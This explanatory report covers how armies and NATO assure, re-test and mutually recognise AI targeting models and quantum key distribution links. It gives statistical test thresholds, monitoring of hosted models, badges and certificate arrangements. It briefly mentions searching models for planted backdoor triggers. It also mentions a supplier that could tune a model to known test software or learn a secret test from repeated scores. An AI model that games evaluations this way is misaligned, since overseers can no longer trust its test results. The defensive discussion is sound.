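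In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that ended contractor support for the Pentagon's independent test office and left it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The armed services still run their own operational tests, but fewer people outside the services can check them.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's rules for buying software to an imagined targeting system. It finds that a programme must combine the core rules with separate guidance from the department's digital and AI office to cover AI testing explicitly. A team that follows the core rules alone could overlook AI-specific measures and the need to establish the conditions in which the system works.

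### What a change does to earlier evidence

A certificate covers one exact version of a system, but systems keep changing after they are fielded. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for defence, therefore calls for a plan for maintaining assurance throughout a system's life.

Retraining can alter every weight in the drone's model, so the model may develop a new weakness even if its average performance improves. Suppose the old model finds 920 of 1,000 armoured vehicles and the new one finds 940. The new model may have found 65 vehicles that the old one missed, but missed 45 that the old one found. If most of those 45 are the same type of troop carrier, a unit facing that type is worse off. JSP 936 therefore requires tests of both new and existing behaviour after an update.

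A software patch may change the pixels that reach the model without changing its weights. An evaluator can replay recorded flights through the old and new software and compare the labels, without knowing the correct ones. Suppose the labels match for 60,000 different vehicles, a fifth of them buses. With 95% confidence, the patch changes the label of fewer than one vehicle in 20,000. Even if all the affected vehicles are buses, that is at most one bus in 4,000. Adding this to the original limit of one error in 1,000 buses gives 1.25 in 1,000, slightly above the claimed limit. The original test should therefore leave some margin. Each patch adds to the total, so the evaluator eventually has to repeat the full test.

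A replacement laser in the QKD link may differ in brightness, wavelength or response to injected light. If the average number of photons per pulse rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the share of non-empty pulses with two or more photons rises from about one in twenty to about one in ten. The security proof may still be correct, but the module no longer meets its assumptions until somebody adjusts the attenuator.

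A drifting detector may weaken the link with or without warning. If false clicks raise the error rate from 2% to 5%, the modules detect the change and shorten the key to keep it secret, so the usable fraction falls from about 72% to 43%. The two detectors may instead drift apart in efficiency. If one registers 22% of photons and the other 18%, then 55% of the raw bits have the same value. An eavesdropper can exploit this bias without causing an error, unless the receiver randomly swaps the detectors' roles.

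Evidence can lose its value even when the product stays the same. The enemy may adopt a new vehicle, or researchers may publish a new attack, as they did with the energy-time attack on QKD detectors. Under the Common Criteria, the certification body can therefore have an unchanged product reassessed against newer attacks. When a product changes, the supplier analyses the effect under a procedure called *assurance continuity*, and the certification body decides whether to extend the certificate or require a new evaluation.

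*White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, warns that systems that keep learning in service create assurance problems beyond those of fixed models. If drones learned in flight, each would soon have a different model, and none would match the one that was tested. For now, the army should collect new pictures in flight and retrain the model on the ground.

### Two re-certification decisions

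Suppose a new type of electric bus becomes common where the army flies, and the supplier retrains the model to recognise it. Suppose also that the sender's laser fails at one headquarters, and the manufacturer replaces it with a newer type.

| | Drone with retrained model | QKD link with new laser |
|---|---|---|
| Test again | Error rates on fresh vehicles, disguises, gradient attacks, search for triggers, confidence scores | Pulse brightness, wavelength, accuracy of the states, response to injected light, total isolation |
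| Carry over | Security chip's certificate, parts records, camera tests, leakage tests if the network structure and accelerator are unchanged | Protocol, proof, access controls, receiver tests |
| Suspend use if | The signature check fails, errors exceed the agreed limit, somebody finds a planted trigger | Isolation falls below the proof's requirement, an intruder may have reached a module, a new attack works |

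The drone's old test pictures are useful for comparing versions, but they cannot support the new claim if the supplier used the results to improve the model. The technician has to measure isolation again because replacing the laser involved opening the module and reconnecting its fibre. If isolation has fallen, the army should treat keys made since the last good measurement as suspect.

CSIS would treat retraining on new data within the same operational design domain as a routine update that needs no full requalification. This is a sensible way to reduce paperwork and waiting time, but it doesn't justify skipping the bus test, because even routine retraining can change any label. CSIS also recommends that contracts specify in advance what triggers retraining and who decides.

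A trigger needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the fleet sees 2,000 buses a month. If the model's error rate is at the claimed limit, it mislabels two a month on average, and would mislabel seven or more by chance less than once in 200 months. If the true rate rises to five in 1,000, the chance of at least seven errors in a month is about 87%. An alarm at seven therefore catches a serious deterioration quickly and rarely goes off when the model is within its limit. This only works if somebody notices the errors, so a second person should regularly check a random sample of the recordings.

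If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, JSP 936 requires commanders to take it out of use until the appropriate authority has reviewed it. Sometimes a narrower restriction is enough. For example, if the army loses a drone, it can suspend the claim about disguises but keep using the labels where disguises are unlikely.

### Models the supplier can change

These procedures assume that the army has the file. A *hosted* model runs on the supplier's computers, and the army sees only its inputs and outputs. The supplier can replace the weights, hidden instructions or safety filters overnight, and the army has no hash to check for the change.

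NATO relies on such a service for part of its cyber defence. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that NATO's communications agency, NCIA, has access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, too many for people to read in full. Libero's *OpenAI entra nella difesa informatica della Nato* notes that this figure does not measure how well the models work, and that the networks involved, the handling of data and the commercial terms remain unclear.

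The best published figures come from two EU bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, which used models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects. Libero reports that the models flagged 220 possible flaws, and that the software's maintainers had confirmed 84 of the 88 they had assessed, or about 95%. This rate is good evidence that the findings were worth checking, but not that the models found most of the flaws. The rate also combines results from several models, so it cannot serve as a baseline for one version.

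The risk of an unannounced change to a model depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it only reports possible flaws, an expert can check each one, as Poland's CERT Polska did on real systems. The main harm from a worse version would then be that it missed flaws its predecessor would have found, and nobody would notice them. An agent that can change a live network could do damage before anyone noticed a difference in its behaviour.

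A customer can monitor a hosted model by regularly giving it software with planted flaws. Suppose the model normally finds 80% of them, and the customer sets an alarm that gives a false warning about once in 700 tests. If the detection rate drops to 70%, a test with 50 flaws triggers the alarm only about one time in seven, while a test with 500 almost always does. The supplier must not know the test software, or it could tune the model to it.

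The contract has to cover risks that testing cannot. CSIS recommends minimum notice before a supplier materially changes or withdraws a service, and copies of the weights and data held by a neutral third party in case the supplier fails. The customer should also insist on a fixed version that stays available until the next one has been tested. NCIA's head, Dylan Browne, expects usage data to help the agency "evaluate competing solutions", according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). That will be easier if NCIA keeps its own tests and can run them on any supplier's model. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* draws a similar lesson from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, saying the military had no independent way to evaluate a model it depended on.

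### Speed against rigour

Delay also harms soldiers, who go without a useful system or continue with an older, worse one. In a June 2026 letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the ministry claims that the capabilities of AI models double every four months. Since April 2026, it has had a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI. Previously, contracts worth more than £20 million took an average of 6.5 years to award, according to CSIS.

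Assurance has not kept up. A software supplier told Resilience Media (2026) that it had spent seven or eight months on assurance paperwork for one British defence customer, not counting engineering time. This is one company's complaint, and it has an interest in lighter rules. But if its experience is typical, the paperwork alone takes more than twice as long as the fast lane. A supplier that releases a new model every three months would have released two more before finishing the first one's documents.

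The tests need 2,995 buses however urgent the purchase, so the army should not shorten them to save time. Much of the delay the supplier described came from static documents that officials review by hand and suppliers rewrite. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, clear and consistent requirements should save the most time. The army could also separate the parts that change slowly from those that change often. It should evaluate the drone's security chip, update mechanism and access controls at length, because the results will last for years. For the model, it should pay once for a test range, a supply of fresh vehicles and software that runs the standard attacks automatically, so that testing the next version takes weeks.

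## How allies write standards and accept each other's certificates

An allied army that wants to buy the same surveillance drone and show its labels on a shared map needs equipment that can read the drone's messages and a reason to believe the labels. It could repeat the test on 2,995 buses, but if all 32 NATO members did that, they would photograph about 96,000 buses to check one model. Relying on the first army's evidence would take far less work, provided the two armies agree on what the laboratory tested and how.

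### From a proposal to a NATO standard

NATO's technical standards depend on its members' consent. A member country or a NATO body proposes a standard, a committee decides whether it is needed, and a working group of national experts drafts it. Each government can then ratify the draft, ratify it with reservations, ratify it for later use or decline. A reservation might exempt a country's older radars. Once enough governments have ratified the draft, the director of the NATO Standardization Office promulgates the agreement, known as a STANAG. Each country must still write it into its own regulations and contracts and change its equipment, which can take years. A buyer therefore can't tell from a supplier's claim to "meet the NATO standard" which allies' equipment will work with the product.

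SAPIENT, a protocol from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is partway through this process. It lets radars, jammers and command systems from different manufacturers exchange information. Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems* (2026) describes its use in Latvia in August 2026, at an exercise with 650 people from 24 countries. In earlier NATO trials it had linked more than 70 systems, some of which worked immediately when plugged in. Armies are using the protocol before their governments have ratified it, which gives the drafters practical experience but leaves each country free to keep a different protocol.

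A SAPIENT sensor interprets its own data and sends a short report, which may include an object's position, type and a confidence score. If a drone reports "armoured vehicle, 0.9", any SAPIENT system can read the message. But labels scored 0.9 may be right nine times in ten from one army's model and only five times in ten from another's. Both models would pass a test of conformity with the protocol, so an ally receiving the reports still needs to know each model's error rate at a given score.

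In its digital strategy of January 2026, NATO advises members to follow its digital principles, but makes the same framework mandatory for any country that joins the shared networks of a NATO-led operation. An army that ignores the rules when it buys a drone may therefore have to modify the drone just before a deployment, when there is least time to retest it.

### The AI certification standard

NATO's first AI strategy, from 2021, set out six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under reliability, members commit to define each application's uses clearly and to test it for those uses throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification procedures. They also agreed that AI needs security certification requirements, such as audits that stress-test a system.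 The principles contain no thresholds, so two armies could both follow them and accept very different error rates.

NATO's defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to make the principles more concrete, with one nominee from each country. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO (2023) expected it to finish by the end of that year. The standard was meant to include quality controls and to help companies and institutions check new AI projects against international law and NATO's values.

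NATO does not appear to have published the standard since. It may have issued it internally, because the board's first task was to produce tools for NATO's own organisations. In the board's founding document, NATO requires those organisations to comply with the standard "once issued" and lets member countries choose whether to use it.

Even a published standard would not have settled whether the ally can accept the drone. The board planned a *process standard*, which covers how a team develops and manages a system, not how well the system performs. Two suppliers can follow the same process and deliver models with different error rates. The standard could still have ensured that both kept the same records, which would have saved the ally a good deal of work.

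NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and gave more attention to shared testing. It aims for an Alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI, using test centres affiliated with DIANA, its innovation accelerator. The strategy's public summary doesn't set common test procedures or require allies to accept each other's results. According to NATO's *Innovation Support Mechanisms*, DIANA now has more than 200 test centres, so the Alliance probably lacks agreed methods rather than places to test.

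### Innovation ranges and the badge

In June 2025 NATO's leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which new technology should generally reach the armed forces within 24 months. NATO (2025) allows about 12 of those months for testing and integration. The plan also encourages members to voluntarily recognise each other's certification standards faster. It introduces *innovation ranges*, where companies can test products in realistic conditions, and *innovation badges* for products that pass these tests.

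Six countries signed a letter of intent to host NATO Innovation Ranges (Finnish Ministry of Defence, *Finland prepared to host NATO Innovation Range*, 2025). NATO lists five pilot ranges because Finland and Sweden share one, for communications. The other four cover cyber technology (Estonia), underwater systems (Italy), shallow waters (the Netherlands), and drones and defences against them (Latvia). The host countries run the ranges themselves. The Latvian range held its first test campaign from 9 to 13 March 2026 (NATO, 2026).

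UK Defence Journal (2026) gives the fullest public description of the badge. Testers score a system from one to ten for each use, such as defending a convoy or a stretch of border, so a system can do well in one role and badly in another. Observers from the other ranges attend to keep the method consistent. The badge applies to the configuration tested. A significant change reduces the badge's validity, while a minor update may not, and NATO was still negotiating with its members over which changes count as significant.

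A NATO official told the journal that the badge is "not a certification" but an assurance level from a trusted party. NATO wanted to avoid the delay and legal weight of a formal certificate. Companies may not keep to this distinction. *NATO put technologies to the test at the Innovation Range event* (2026), an article by the Finnish participant Millog, refers to "Innovation Badge certifications". NATO hopes the badge will become a de facto requirement for selling counter-drone systems to its members. A company that failed to get one could then lose its market without having had the published criteria and right of appeal it could expect from a formal scheme.

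The scores will be unreliable if they are based on too few trials. Defense News' *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe’s counter-drone* (2026) reports on demonstrations in May, where one interceptor hit its target, missed and then hit again. Two hits in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 99%. If a badge score reflected the success rate, estimating a rate near 75% to within five percentage points would take nearly 300 attempts. Observers can check that the ranges follow the same procedure, but they cannot make up for a small sample. Most of the observers also come from ranges that specialise in something other than drones.

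Frequent updates are another difficulty. Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation, told Defense News that drone tactics in Ukraine changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025. He wanted a test campaign about every six weeks and expected companies to retest for a new badge after changing a system. A supplier that issues a significant update every three weeks would release two new versions between campaigns, so its badge would usually apply to a version no longer in use.

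NATO planned the first badges for September 2026, once members had agreed the rules. It does not seem to have announced any badge or published any scores from the pilot, and it is unclear whether the pilot took place. The related procurement was late. Palestini had expected contracts for 18 counter-drone systems by the summer, followed by standardised tests in September. NATO launched the marketplace on 5 November with 16 systems from five companies, chosen from nearly 100 applicants, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Franco-Ukrainian Alta Ares wins 6 of 16 NATO counter-drone system lots*.

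NATO members can order the 16 counter-drone systems in its marketplace without a new tender. UA.News' *NATO launches marketplace with 16 counter-drone systems* (2026) reports that NATO's communications agency assessed the companies' proposals against four scenarios and that, according to NATO, forces in member countries and Ukraine have already used the systems. Use in combat is valuable evidence, but an ally cannot calculate an error rate from it without the number of attempts and failures. NATO has set aside €3.1 million for more tests. If each test interception cost €20,000, the money would pay for 155, or about ten per system. Even if a system hit all ten targets, this would show, with 95% confidence, only that its success rate is above 74%.

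### What mutual recognition covers

Countries already recognise each other's security certificates under formal agreements, each of which limits the assurance levels it covers. The widest is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which has more than 30 member countries. Since 2014 they have recognised certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product conforms to a protection profile written jointly by an international community. Under SOG-IS, an agreement between European governments, members recognise certificates up to EAL4 for products in general, and above that for smart cards and hardware with security boxes, two fields in which their laboratories have long experience.

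The EU's scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and replaces the national schemes that issued certificates under SOG-IS. An EUCC certificate issued in one EU country is valid in all of them. Kernkonzept's *Re-Certification* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Germany's BSI issued one of its first EUCC certificates, at EAL4+, for the German company's *separation kernel*. This is a small program that keeps applications with different security levels apart on one computer.

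Suppose a manufacturer has its QKD modules certified under the German protection profile, at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5.

| Arrangement | What another member has to recognise |
|---|---|
| Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement | The evaluation up to EAL2, with resistance to basic attacks |
| SOG-IS | The evaluation up to EAL4, with resistance to enhanced-basic attacks |
| EUCC | The whole certificate, if the scheme allows one |

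A Canadian or American buyer sees "AVA_VAN.5" on the certificate, but the buyer's government has agreed to rely on much less. It has not agreed to trust the German laboratory's search for attacks that a foreign intelligence service could carry out, and that search is the main reason to pay for such an evaluation.

The condition in the last row matters because EUCC restricts certificates at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. A product qualifies if it belongs to one of the two specialised fields or if the EU has listed its protection profile for this purpose. Otherwise, the certifier must justify an exception. A QKD manufacturer therefore needs one of these routes, as well as a good product and a laboratory willing to evaluate it.

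None of these arrangements requires a country to accept the drone's error rates. For the bus test, the two armies would need their own agreement specifying the file's hash, the test procedure and the conditions sampled.

### Why classified use needs national approval

A faulty device on a classified network can expose a country's secrets, and often its allies' secrets too, so governments decide for themselves which devices to trust. The Common Criteria arrangement lets members refuse to recognise a certificate when they intend to use the product to protect classified information, and EU law leaves defence and national security to the member states.

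The requirements are also partly secret. *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements*, a project report from Lithuania's Mykolas Romeris University, explains that NATO's main information security policies are classified or restricted. The university had to reconstruct their content from public documents and academic papers, so its account is reliable on the structure but not on the details. According to the report, NATO accreditation means that a system that meets EU market rules must still satisfy the responsible security authority before it handles classified information on a NATO network.

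Kernkonzept, for example, has one product version with an EUCC certificate and a separate version that it describes as accredited up to the German level GEHEIM and NATO SECRET. The two share a technology, and evidence from one evaluation may help with the other, but a buyer cannot substitute one version for the other.

If the two headquarters were in different countries, both national authorities would have to approve the link. Each would examine the encryption devices, rooms and staff at its own end, and would need some assurance about the other end, because an intruder could read the traffic at either. The EU has a useful procedure for encryption products that protect its classified information, in which a qualified authority in a second member state evaluates the product again. This takes time, but it lets the second country examine the evidence itself instead of relying on a certificate.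 The headquarters would probably get approval for PQC sooner than for QKD, because NATO wants to speed up the adoption of PQC.

### Work by AUKUS and the European Defence Agency

Australia, the UK and the US cooperate on AI and quantum technology under the second part of their AUKUS partnership. In April 2023 they tested a joint swarm of AI-equipped drones and ground vehicles in England. According to the three governments, they exchanged models between countries and retrained them in flight while the swarm detected and tracked military targets. This is more integration than most allies have tried, but retraining in flight is hard to reconcile with a certificate that covers one exact file. A separate AUKUS arrangement for quantum technology began with navigation and timing. The governments have published announcements and fact sheets but apparently no common test procedures or error rates.

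The three countries have at least made it easier to exchange such evidence. In 2024 the US exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and the UK from export licences, but excluded some sensitive technologies.

The European Defence Agency's working group on trustworthy AI has published more, including the guide to risks and the annexes on attacks and test scenarios described earlier. These documents are public, so an army outside the EU could use them to write its own requirements. But they are advice, and the agency does not certify products or require its members to accept one another's tests.

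### Quantum committees and certification projects

Standards bodies have only recently set up committees for quantum technology as a whole. ISO and IEC created JTC 3 in 2024 and published a vocabulary for quantum computing the same year. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC formed JTC 22 in 2023, after a preparatory group had published a roadmap of the standards that industry would need. A vocabulary and a roadmap help people write further standards, but a laboratory can't use them to test a device. For now, a QKD evaluator depends mainly on ETSI's protection profile and ISO/IEC 23837, which was written by the older ISO/IEC committee for IT security.

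Laboratories also need equipment and trained staff. The German project QuNET+BlueCert, with a budget of €3.28 million, runs from January 2024 to December 2026 and is designing a model laboratory for QKD. In May 2024 Seyfarth, in *Approach to a National Evaluation Laboratory and Metrology*, stated that no accepted process for evaluating QKD systems existed. He set out these steps for creating one:

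1. Collect the characteristics of the components, the known attacks and the existing standards in a catalogue of requirements.
2. Decide what to measure for each requirement.
3. Turn this list into a measurement procedure, and build any instruments that do not exist yet.
4. Try out the procedure on real systems.
5. Hand it over to licensed laboratories and a certification authority, and keep it up to date as new attacks appear.

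The project covers three systems, including one that uses entangled photons, which the German protection profile excludes. It is deliberately limited to one example laboratory and some environmental influences. Governments would still have to approve the resulting standards before anyone could base a certificate on them. Seyfarth works for BearingPoint, a consultancy taking part in the project, but he is frank about how much work remains.

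Nostradamus, led by Deutsche Telekom, is building a test facility for the EU's planned quantum communication network, and QUARTERNEXT also works towards certified European QKD equipment. Neither appears to have published a test report or a certificate for a device. They would help most by publishing a comparison in which several laboratories measure the same module without knowing each other's results. If one laboratory measured 170 decibels of isolation and another 150, their countries would have good reason not to accept each other's certificates yet.

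### Common standards and control of the software

Allies agree that their systems should work together but disagree on who should control the technology that makes this possible. *NATO's digital arsenal* (2026), from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), criticises the Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating drones from different manufacturers. The US presents it as open source, but the US Air Force manages its updates and distribution. Developers at two European drone makers told ECFR that they could not see substantial parts of the code. American export rules also cover some of the code, so the US could restrict where European drones containing it are sold or used. ECFR cites the British and French cruise missiles supplied to Ukraine, which at first could not strike targets inside Russia because their mission planning relied on American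 software and data.

ECFR proposes letting every participating government read the source code and having an independent multinational authority certify, manage and distribute the software. If the US refuses, ECFR says the Europeans and their closest partners should build their own, though it admits this would be expensive.

Allies could reasonably accept the American software because it already exists, and a single version would need only one main evaluation and one set of corrections. They would also avoid relying on a multinational authority that might take weeks to agree on an urgent patch. But a flaw in the software would affect every ally's drones at once, and evaluators who can't see the code can't do the more demanding kinds of vulnerability analysis.

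An ally becomes dependent when it has to install code that it cannot inspect, change or keep using without another government's permission. SAPIENT also came from one government, but allies can adopt it without this dependence because Britain published the specification and any company can write its own software to follow it. Even with open code, reading it would not reveal what a trained model has learned, so the multinational authority would also need access to the weights and the test data.

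### Sharing results without revealing weaknesses

A full test report can help attackers as well as allies. If a laboratory finds that a QKD module's isolation is poor at 1,150 nanometres, an ally needs to know before connecting to it, but an attacker could use the same finding to choose a laser. Pictures of disguised buses in a report would reveal which disguises an army has thought of. Sharing is often limited for legal or political reasons as well as technical ones. IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting While Searching for Cheaper* describes NATO as a coalition with national systems, rules and sensitivities, and reports that the alliance is working on a common architecture that does not require every member to use the same equipment.

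Two armies could support a stronger claim about a model by pooling their test results, without sharing any pictures. Suppose each tests the same model file on 1,500 of its own buses and finds no errors. Each can then claim an error rate below about 0.2%, which isn't enough. With 3,000 buses between them, they can claim a rate below 0.1%, at least for an equal mix of the two armies' conditions. They need to exchange only the file's hash, the procedure and the counts. They must also agree to report every test, because an unreported bad result would make the combined figure worthless.

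To test a model against disguises, the ally could keep its pictures secret and run the model in its own laboratory, but the supplier would then have to trust the ally with the weights. If the supplier refuses, a laboratory that both sides accept could hold the model and the pictures and return only the score. That laboratory should limit the number of attempts, because a supplier that submits many versions can learn about the secret test from its scores.

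National authorities could use their existing rules for classified information to exchange the score of the best known attack on a QKD module and the list of attacks tried, even if the public certificate omits both.

### Civil or military standards

In 2021 NATO committed to working with civil standards bodies so that military and civil AI standards are compatible. Civil standards have more reviewers and more laboratories that can apply them, and small suppliers can read them. In July 2026 NATO (2026) promised to help such suppliers navigate certification and accreditation. The Atlantic Council argues that unless members align their standards and procurement rules, successful tests at the ranges will not lead to wider use.

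The objection to civil standards is that they may be written for the wrong opponent. A test for a civilian traffic camera, for example, need not include anyone who disguises buses to provoke an air strike. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. MRU recommends designing a system for both civil and military use to meet the stricter military requirements from the start, and treating the civil version as a subset. This avoids a later redesign, but a small company can hardly design for requirements it is not allowed to read, and its civil customers may not want to pay for them.

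The QKD profile suggests the choice is less stark. A civil standards body wrote it on the assumption that foreign intelligence services would attack. An army can use it as it stands and add its own requirement for availability. For the drone, allies could take vocabulary, record-keeping and statistical methods from civil standards and write a short military supplement on disguises, jamming and captured equipment. Only the examples in that supplement would have to be secret.
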